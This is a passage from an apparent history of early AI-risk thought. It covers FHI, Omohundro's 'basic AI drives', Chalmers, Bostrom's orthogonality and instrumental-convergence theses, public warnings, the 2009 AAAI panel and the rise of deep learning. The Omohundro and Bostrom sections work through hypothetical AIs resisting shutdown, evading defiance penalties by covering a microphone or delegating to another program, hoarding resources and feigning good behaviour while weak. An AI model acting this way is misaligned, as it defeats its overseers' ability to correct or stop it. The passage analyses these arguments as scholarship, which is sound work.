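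He wanted superintelligence soon because, like Yudkowsky, he hoped it would protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70 per cent. But this assumes that hurrying does not make superintelligence more dangerous. If haste raised its risk from 30 to 50 per cent, humanity's chance of survival would fall to 50 per cent, and it would be better to develop superintelligence slowly, even if nanotechnology came first.

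### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a writer on computing and technology, provided its first funding through the Oxford school that then bore his name. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's long-standing researchers, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warned that his account was neither unbiased nor complete. What surprised him most was that FHI had started at all, since academic funders prefer research with a track record and a clear place in a discipline, and FHI had neither.

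In the first years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and AI was not their main subject. Their first large project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers worked on ways of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities, and shared offices and much of this work with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg says that they did some of this work to satisfy grants and to look respectable to other academics. He describes ENHANCE as partly a shelter that let them pursue their own questions while delivering what the funder wanted.

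In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Ćirković published their book on the subject. The conference brought together people who had been working on separate dangers, and AI was one of several topics. Yudkowsky spoke there, and the book includes his chapter on AI, described above.

FHI was founded in 2005, seven years before the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, but it made AI a main topic only around 2010. By then its researchers expected human enhancement to matter less in the coming years than AI or catastrophic risks, and the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing had begun to outgrow the rest. The institute held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

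### Omohundro and the chess robot

Omohundro (2008) made the case for instrumental convergence from outside academia, while running Self-Aware Systems, a small company in Palo Alto. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives". He meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

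Omohundro outlined the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a chess robot. Unless people designed it very carefully, he said, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The argument applied whether the robot ran on neural networks, theorem provers or something else, because he assumed only that the system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

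His argument starts with self-improvement. A chess-playing robot that finds a faster way to learn will play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to change its own software. But a careless change could alter its goal, and it would then pursue something else. It therefore has reason to study itself first and work out exactly what its goal is. Once it has more than one goal, such as playing both chess and checkers well, it needs a way to weigh them against each other. Economists do this with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

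Omohundro drew on a theorem from economics. An agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising expected utility can waste resources by its own standards. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 each time to move to the city they prefer. After three moves they are back where they began and $300 poorer. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit, but a machine that can inspect its own design might look for all of them. He concluded that self-improving systems would come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory.

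The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is its worth by the agent's own goal. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins (the figures are invented). It has won 10 games, and its operator is about to switch it off. If it lets her, the total stays at 10. If it tries to block the switch, it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and winning another 1,000 games.

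EU(allow) = 1 × 10 = 10

EU(resist) = 0.6 × 1,010 + 0.4 × 10 = 610

The robot resists, and it would still resist with only a 1 per cent chance of success, because the expected utility would be 0.01 × 1,010 + 0.99 × 10, which is 20. Survival itself has no value in the calculation, and the robot stays on because it cannot win games when it is off.

The robot resists because its utility function counts only chess games won, over an open-ended future. If the function counted only games won before the operator reached for the switch, both actions would score 10 and the robot would have no reason to resist. If it counted all future games but subtracted 1,000 for defying an order, resisting would score 610 − 1,000 = −390, and the robot would let her switch it off. The resistance therefore comes from pursuing a goal that extends past the moment of switching off and gives no weight to the operator's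 wishes, and high intelligence alone would not produce it.

Omohundro doubted that rules such as a penalty for defying orders would hold. A robot that loses points for defiance could cover its microphone before the order arrives and keep its 1,010 games without a penalty. Similarly, a system given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another program to do the forbidden work, since an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

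The remaining drives follow in much the same way. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a chess robot would resist having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess. It would also gather space, time, energy and matter, which help with nearly every goal, regardless of who loses them. If the robot's goal is to increase an internal count of games won, it may raise the count without playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres press a lever instead of eating. Omohundro treated this cheating as a fault that could be avoided by giving the robot a goal about games in the world instead.

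He also allowed some exceptions to the drive to preserve goals. Carl Shulman, who later worked with Bostrom, suggested one of them. An agent in a conflict might gain by adopting a real desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, even if taking revenge would leave the agent worse off, because the opponent would then be less likely to attack.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled red-faced audience members standing up to shout at him when he presented the switch-off argument in his early lectures. Bostrom, who broadly agreed with him, raised a better objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if somebody clever offers it the right bets. An agent that does not expect to meet such a person, or that never bets, has little reason to spend effort removing every inconsistency.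 The theorem therefore gives less reason than Omohundro suggested to expect every advanced machine to become a perfect maximiser. The switch-off argument still holds, as long as the machine plans ahead reasonably well for a goal that needs it running.

### Chalmers and the size of the advantage

A chess robot that resists its operator is only a nuisance if she can get a colleague to help her unplug it. A machine that resists people would endanger humanity only if it were far more capable than those trying to stop it. The usual reason for expecting such a machine was Good's intelligence explosion, which academic philosophers had mostly ignored until 2010.

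David Chalmers, who was at the Australian National University and well known for his work on consciousness, began to think about it seriously when the Singularity Summit invited him to speak in 2009. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, said that his main themes were already familiar outside universities. He wanted to analyse them in the way philosophers do and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He called AI of at least human level "AI", anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person "AI+", and anything as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse "AI++". His argument was then:

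- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- So before too long there will be AI++.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of the argument also applied only if nothing prevented intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others.

Chalmers supported his first premise partly with an argument about the brain. If the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, then the simulation will behave much as a person does. Some philosophers denied that such a simulation would really think or understand anything. Chalmers disagreed, but he also made their objection irrelevant by defining intelligence, for this purpose, entirely by behaviour, since a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world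 whether or not it is conscious.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If every generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, on some measure, the forty-ninth generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself. He answered that small differences in ability among people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, already produce large differences in what they can design. This makes rapid improvement plausible but gives little indication of how long the gains would continue.

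A sudden lead also requires that nobody else keeps up. Hanson had raised this point against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Chalmers reached a related conclusion through a different argument. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors might make an explosion inevitable if it came first, but any AI+ systems that already existed might control it and block the path to AI++. He thought a lack of will to go further, or active prevention, was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

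Chalmers, the most prominent philosopher to take up the subject before 2012, disagreed with Vinge and others who had predicted dates from the growth of computing power. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

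Chalmers also gave the paper as a public lecture at Oxford in May 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 contributions. The contributors differed considerably in how much they shared his concern. The philosopher Jesse Prinz considered a case in which humanity is doomed either way, asked whether we should care, and answered "Perhaps not."

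### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's 2012 paper named the claims about goals and defended them in more detail. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind could have almost any combination of intelligence and final goal. For example, an extremely intelligent mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

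The natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then do it, as Yudkowsky had believed when he founded the Singularity Institute. Bostrom first replied with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, so a machine could know every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. He did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he added that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

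Bostrom used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends, which was all he meant by intelligence. This definition protects the thesis from the objection that some goals are irrational, but it also limits the thesis to showing that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible. The thesis leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

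Bostrom then reworked Omohundro's drives as instrumental values. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would call that a drive. The values he listed were preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. For software, he considered keeping the goal more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself does not need to avoid deletion as long as a copy with the same goal carries on.

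Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal could have a use for unlimited resources. He considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that there are 32, or that all of them meet the specification. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, and another inspection would make it 99.99 per cent sure, the inspection adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, where success is worth 1. It could go on checking indefinitely and gather more resources to check with. Bostrom made this conditional on the machine giving up nothing it values in the process. A penalty of 0.001 for each inspection would outweigh the gain and stop it here, so the argument shows that a limited goal is not enough for safety but doesn't rule out making one safe.

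Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, raised a difficulty for any such forecast. Shanahan (2012) cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, and asked how much harder an AI+ would be to understand. Chalmers had also admitted that it might be a mistake to describe such systems in terms of values at all. Bostrom claimed to predict only what a superintelligence would seek, and accepted that it might use methods that had never occurred to us. Even this prediction is a substantial claim, and it requires the machine to have some stable final goal.

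His case for unlimited acquisition concerned a superintelligence with no serious competitors, which could send out self-copying probes and build with the matter of other solar systems. He said that if a superintelligence might face others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood, and that these might be important qualifications. The argument is therefore strongest when combined with the claim that one machine gets far ahead, since a paperclip maker with rivals might have to bargain with them.

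Bostrom concluded that nobody should assume a superintelligence would leave people alone just because its goal has nothing to do with them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could use the matter that people are made of, and people might try to switch it off. Mark Waser, by contrast, had argued in 2008 that minds of many kinds would be drawn towards ethical behaviour. His argument has some merit, because cooperation often helps an agent reach its goals. Bostrom accepted that somebody might set things up so that the machine calculates the most digits by helping people. But it would turn against them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. On this view, a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

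Designers might avoid the problem by building a machine without goals of its own. Chalmers considered an AI that only answers questions or carries out set tasks, two years before Karnofsky recommended such tools to the Singularity Institute. He thought it might be safer and a useful first step, but unstable in the long run, since somebody would eventually build an autonomous system as well. He saw more promise in shaping what the machines value. AI based on simulated human brains, for instance, would probably begin with human values, which have faults but which people at least understand.

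Bostrom argued in 2012 that danger would be the default even though designers are free to choose a good goal. He thought a machine built to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one that values human welfare, and that knowing how to build the intelligence would not make it easy to install a particular goal. He gave little argument for the comparison. It is convincing if programmers have to write the goal down, because they can define pi in a line and nobody has managed to define human welfare. It does not obviously hold for a machine that acquires its goals through training.

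## Earlier public warnings and the 2009 panel of AI researchers

The academic papers of 2002 to 2012 had few readers outside philosophy and the Singularity Institute's circle. Several better-known writers, beginning with the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, warned a much larger public about dangers from AI. Their warnings attracted attention but did not lead to a lasting field of research, which makes them the closest comparison for Bostrom's 2014 book. AI researchers took up the question in 2008 through a professional association, and mostly concluded that the public needed reassurance.

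### Bill Joy's essay

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause human extinction. *Wired* magazine made the essay its cover story in April 2000. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and his early software grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, argue with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The passage described people handing more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated to run without them and switching them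 off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in this reasoning, although Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of his.

Unlike the machines in Omohundro's and Bostrom's later papers, no machine in this story resists its operators or seizes power. Joy found another gradual route to disaster in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected robots in a completely free market to displace people, much as northern mammals displaced most of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

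Joy's own argument was that robots and engineered organisms could copy themselves and spread out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. A small group could therefore cause destruction on a scale that had once required a state.

Like Vinge and Bostrom, Joy based his dates on hardware trends. He had expected progress in computer chips to reach physical limits in about 2010, but in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He therefore extended the trend by thirty years and predicted that computers would be about a million times as powerful by 2030, since computing power that doubles every eighteen months doubles twenty times in thirty years. He thought this would make an intelligent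 robot possible, and that a robot able to copy itself would be a small further step. The essay contains almost nothing about how anyone would write the software, and Joy remarked that in all his work on programs and processors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive technology as no safer than the threats it would counter. A protective swarm of nanomachines, for example, might attack the living world. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, though he admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify for technologies with large commercial markets. Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnology but drew the opposite conclusion. Three months after the essay appeared, he founded an institute to build a superintelligence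 as fast as possible.

Joy had a large audience. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz," that CNN had interviewed Joy, and that Joy had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, reported that the magazine *Brill's Content* had put Joy on its November list of the year's influential people because of the essay, then explained why the essay had disappointed him. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, called the essay controversial but treated it as a serious challenge to engineers to think about the morality of their work.

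Joy wanted the discussion to continue. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. Neither the events nor the proposal seems to have led to a lasting programme of research on AI. This may be partly because a call to give up research leaves sympathetic scientists with little to work on. Joy also treated three technologies as one problem, and people who knew the subject told him that others had already written about all of it.

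### Rees and Kurzweil

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had even more scientific standing than Joy. He recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015) that he had titled his 2003 book *Our Final Century?* and that his publisher deleted the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

Rees doubted the singularity and, as Burden and colleagues recount, compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. He still included superintelligent computers among the century's new hazards, along with engineered diseases and runaway nanomachines. These positions are compatible because he thought an unlikely danger could still deserve attention. The physicist Robert Park, reviewing the book in *End of the world?* (2003), explained that Rees multiplied the chance of a disaster by the number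 of people it would kill. By that measure, a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance of killing all 6.3 billion people then alive counts as much as the certain death of 6,300.

This method's weakness is that nobody could measure the first number. Park put the chance that nanomachines would consume the Earth at zero. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they stop multiplying when the local food runs out. This is also a good objection to Joy's argument from self-replication, but it has less force against a machine intelligent enough to find more food. The case for danger from AI needed an account of what such a machine would do and why. Neither Joy nor Rees supplied one, though Yudkowsky was working on it at the time.

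The book received wide coverage, and doc.surf's entry on it lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and the *New York Times*. But readers could easily miss the part about AI. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, discussed governments with terrible weapons, terrorists, and scientists who might destroy the world by accident with a particle accelerator, but did not mention AI. He also thought Rees was too gloomy in giving civilisation even odds of survival. A hostile reviewer at Fourmilab complained that Rees dismissed Kurzweil as a "guru" but introduced Joy by his achievements, so Rees evidently took Joy's form of the warning more seriously than the singularity.

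The book did not lead to an organisation for AI risk within two years. Bostrom founded his institute at Oxford in 2005, but other people funded it and it had a different main subject. In 2012, Rees and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price set up a project on existential risk, with money that the NZ Herald reported came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Rees's standing therefore helped to create an institution, but only nine years after the book.

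Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was more optimistic than cautionary. He predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045, and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress. Joy had reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance" of coming through, and that Kurzweil admitted people always accused him of optimism. In the 2005 book he argued that AI would be embedded in human bodies and brains and would reflect human values "because it will be us". His argument doesn't apply to a powerful AI that somebody builds as a separate machine before any such merger. Joy doubted the merger too, because he thought a person who had become software would probably not remain human in any sense we understand.

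Yudkowsky had challenged Kurzweil on the same point. Maisonneuve (2010) describes him asking Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings whether the singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it. Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky objected that Kurzweil presented the future as a continuation of existing trends, which left people nothing to decide. If the outcome depended on how people designed the first superintelligence, they had work to do, and a forecast of a good result on a fixed date gave them no reason to do it.

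Kurzweil still did more than anyone else to make the singularity familiar. The Singularity Institute held its first Summit the year after his book came out, and by the summer of 2009 Singularity University was teaching courses in California. Because of his success, AI researchers largely had his version in mind when they decided to respond to talk of superintelligence.

### The panel of 2008 and 2009

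The response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought AI researchers would eventually have to make a statement, because more and more people in technology were talking about the rise of intelligent machines. This talk reminded him, like Rees, of the Rapture.

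AAAI listed 25 panel members, including the two chairs. The members included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, all leading researchers in machine learning or robotics. The panel's instructions, which mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, were to review and respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent computers. The members split into three groups. David McAllester led the group on control and the pace of progress, Milind Tambe led the group on nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law.

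After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. The chairs liked the association, but stressed that the biologists had halted some of their experiments and urgently needed to decide what to do next. They wrote that AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that its own researchers often found the pace disappointing.

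Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the panel's conclusions that August in an interim report of a few pages, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's group wanted to tell people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to problems researchers could already work on.

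The panel did not dismiss the subject entirely. Its members agreed that research into predicting and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected results. Some recommended defining "intelligence explosion" more precisely and separating its possible forms, since technical work might then show how likely each was and what it would lead to. Chalmers, a philosopher, began a similar analysis the same year at the Singularity Summit's invitation.

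Most of the practical suggestions concerned nearer-term problems. The panel worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied a person for a long time before acting in secret. It also discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm, and what happens when machines imitate feelings. Horvitz himself had built a program that expressed sympathy while asking patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor told him the sympathy was a great idea because "I have no time for that."

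### Why most of the panel was sceptical

The interim report describes the panel's comfort but does not explain it, though members gave some of their reasons elsewhere. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Members had also spent their careers watching AI advance more slowly than people had promised. Their guesses about when machines would reach human level ranged from 20 years to 1,000, so even researchers who were calm about the outcome agreed on little.

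Slow past progress is reasonable evidence that nothing dramatic will happen next year, but it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument concerns what happens once machines can design machines. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008 by comparing AI to a nuclear reactor, but the panel could fairly ask for more than an analogy.

The panel also seems to have spent much of its effort on weak versions of the case for AI risk. The chairs presented the concern as one that novels and films had spread among lay people, and cited Kurzweil for the utopian side. The *New York Times* reported that the researchers discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro argued that people might deliberately build a capable machine and give it the wrong goal, which did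 not depend on intelligence arising spontaneously. Omohundro had presented his chess-robot argument at an AI conference in March 2008, but neither the panel's instructions nor its report mentions him, Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Not all the panel's members were sceptical. McAllester, whose group had reviewed the question of control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. In *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) summarised McAllester's two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. Second, a computer would improve itself and the improved version would do so again, in an "AI Chain Reaction". This is the process Good called an intelligence explosion. Fortnow disagreed with McAllester because he believed that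 human self-awareness and reasoning went beyond anything a machine could do.

Mitchell said he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had changed his thinking. However, he now mainly wanted to speak out about how much personal data companies were collecting. The meeting seems to have made some members more concerned about AI's effects on society without making superintelligence a research topic.

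### What the panel led to

The panel presented its work on 15 July at a large AI conference in Pasadena, in an hour-long public session announced in the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009). The *New York Times* then ran its story on the front page, under a headline about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people. *New Scientist* followed with Campbell's *Smart machines* (2009), whose full title included a question about the worst that could happen. The panel had wanted to reassure people, but the coverage brought the alarming possibility to far more readers than the panel's report would ever reach.

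Some people who took the danger seriously objected to the panel's reassurance. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, responded to it in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). The panel had presented itself as a sober alternative to Kurzweil, but Hibbard grouped them together because both had told the public, for quite different reasons, that it need not fear AI.

No fuller report seems to have followed. A book on the singularity reprinted the chairs' text three years later, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). But Horvitz pursued the idea. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme of study to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traced the programme directly to the panel and planned a new assessment of AI every five years.

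Horvitz suggested 18 topics for the programme on AI and society, including loss of control. He still expected the harm from delays in using AI, especially in medicine, to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about it. But he now asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence, and said such studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest ways to make them less likely. The panel's lasting result was this programme, which came five years after the meeting and included the early researchers' question.

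Selman described a larger change over the same five years, in which a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think that progress was accelerating, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, had driven around "blind", he recalled. He attributed part of the acceleration to neural networks, an advance he said nobody had predicted and many researchers had stopped working towards. The panel's expectation of slow, steady progress had therefore failed within a few years. This removes one of the main reasons for the panel's calm, though it does not show that the panel was wrong about an intelligence explosion.

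Selman still saw no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that the existing technologies inside them, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict. Joy's proposal to relinquish robotics faced the same difficulty. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems, a problem AI researchers could study.

### Barrat's book

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published the last popular warning before Bostrom's, *Our Final Invention*, in 2013. He had no scientific reputation and relied on interviews with leading figures in AI. He built the book around Good's argument, and its title echoes Good's phrase about the last invention people would need to make. The website io9 published an extract about the intelligence explosion under the title *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and urged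 its readers to read the book. Sceptics could still joke that human-level AI had been twenty years away for half a century.

Barrat's book was the closest of the earlier warnings in content to the academic arguments, and it dealt only with AI, while Joy and Rees had covered several technologies. Its effect is hard to judge because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared less than a year later and may have had more influence on what followed. No organisation or research programme traces its origin to Barrat's book. AI was at nearly the same stage when the two books came out, so progress in the field cannot by itself explain why *Superintelligence* had so much more effect.

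| Case | Author and standing | Outlet and audience | Visible AI progress at the time | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) | Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems | *Wired* cover story; CNN interview | The first pet robots; champion-level chess programs | A frequent point of reference, but no organisation |
| *Our Final Century* (2003) | Rees, Astronomer Royal | Popular book with reviews in major newspapers | Little that the public would notice | None within two years; Rees co-founded the Cambridge project in 2012 |
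| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Popular book, with a film to follow | A driverless car that Selman called "blind" | A widely known idea of the singularity, mostly as a hope |
| AAAI panel (2008–2009) | Horvitz, Selman and 23 other AI researchers | Short interim report; front page of the *New York Times* | A robot that opened doors and plugged itself in; remotely piloted drones | Stanford's hundred-year study (2014) |
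| *Our Final Invention* (2013) | Barrat, documentary filmmaker | Popular book; extract on io9 | Neural networks beginning to recognise images | No separate result, with Bostrom's book out within a year |

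## The 2012 ImageNet contest and the rise of deep learning

When Barrat's book came out in 2013, neural networks had only just become the best programs for recognising images. They took the lead in 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with about 40 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the network with their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which most people now call AlexNet. Many of its central ideas dated from the 1980s, but they had never worked nearly as well before.

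### The years at the margin

Much of what people know about the years when neural networks were out of favor comes from the researchers who worked on them then. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 leading figures in AI, Ford (2018) credits Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio with keeping neural network research going. All three were looking back after their view had prevailed, so they may remember their opponents as more stubborn than they were.

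LeCun recalled that in the 1970s and early 1980s reviewers would immediately reject any paper that mentioned neural networks. In 1983 Hinton and a colleague disguised one by titling it *Optimal Perceptual Inference*. Neural networks became popular in 1986, when backpropagation gave researchers an efficient way to correct a network's weights. LeCun later built a network at Bell Labs that banks used to read handwriting on cheques. But researchers struggled to train more than a few layers, and Hinton admitted that he and his allies had probably oversold the method. They had expected it to be amazing, he said, "but actually, it was just pretty good."

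In the early 1990s other methods overtook neural networks. The support vector machine, which looks for the clearest boundary between two groups of examples, did better at recognising handwritten digits and needed less adjustment. This was a fair result on the small datasets researchers then had. According to Bengio, very few computer science groups still worked on neural networks by the late 1990s. Hinton disputed that hardly anyone was left, because many psychologists were still interested in them as models of how the mind learns.

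The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds basic research in risky areas, paid for Hinton, LeCun and Bengio to meet in small groups and share unpublished ideas. Hinton put the cost at half a million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute was working on a similar scale, and its winter appeal of 2012 raised $230,000. But the neural network researchers also had university posts and graduate students, and they could test their ideas on problems that sceptics accepted as fair, while nobody had a comparable test for a theory of Friendly AI.

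Their work began to succeed in 2006, when Hinton found a way to train deeper networks one layer at a time. Bengio's group did something similar with autoencoders, which are trained to compress a picture into a shorter description and then rebuild the picture from it. This training needs no labels, because the rebuilt picture is compared with the original. Once a layer had learned to compress its input well, the researchers could add another and train it on the first layer's descriptions.

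Researchers next applied deep learning to speech recognition, and companies were using it before the image contest made it famous. In 2009 two Toronto students showed that a deep network could improve a speech recogniser, and they took the method to IBM and Microsoft as interns. A third student took it to Google, which had neural networks on its Android phones by 2012.

Most researchers in computer vision remained unconvinced. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun at about the time of the contest. The reviewers objected that a network that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2008 about building intelligence without understanding it. His low opinion of neural networks was common among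 vision specialists, most of whom kept it for another four years.

### A million labelled photographs

In the mid-2000s, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who later moved to Stanford, thought that research on recognising objects was stuck. She told Ford that researchers around the world were testing their programs on about 20 kinds of object. A child sees a vast number of things in its first few years, and the internet now had pictures on a similar scale. Li and her collaborators set out to collect these pictures and sort them into categories.

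The result was ImageNet, a set of more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Thousands of people labeled the photographs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. In 1998 Bostrom had wondered where the error figures for training would come from outside narrow, well-defined tasks. For photographs, these labels made it possible to calculate them.

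From 2010, an annual contest used part of the collection. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on 150,000 new photographs. A program made five guesses for each photograph. The main score counted an error only if all five were wrong, which allowed for photographs that show more than one thing.

### How AlexNet worked

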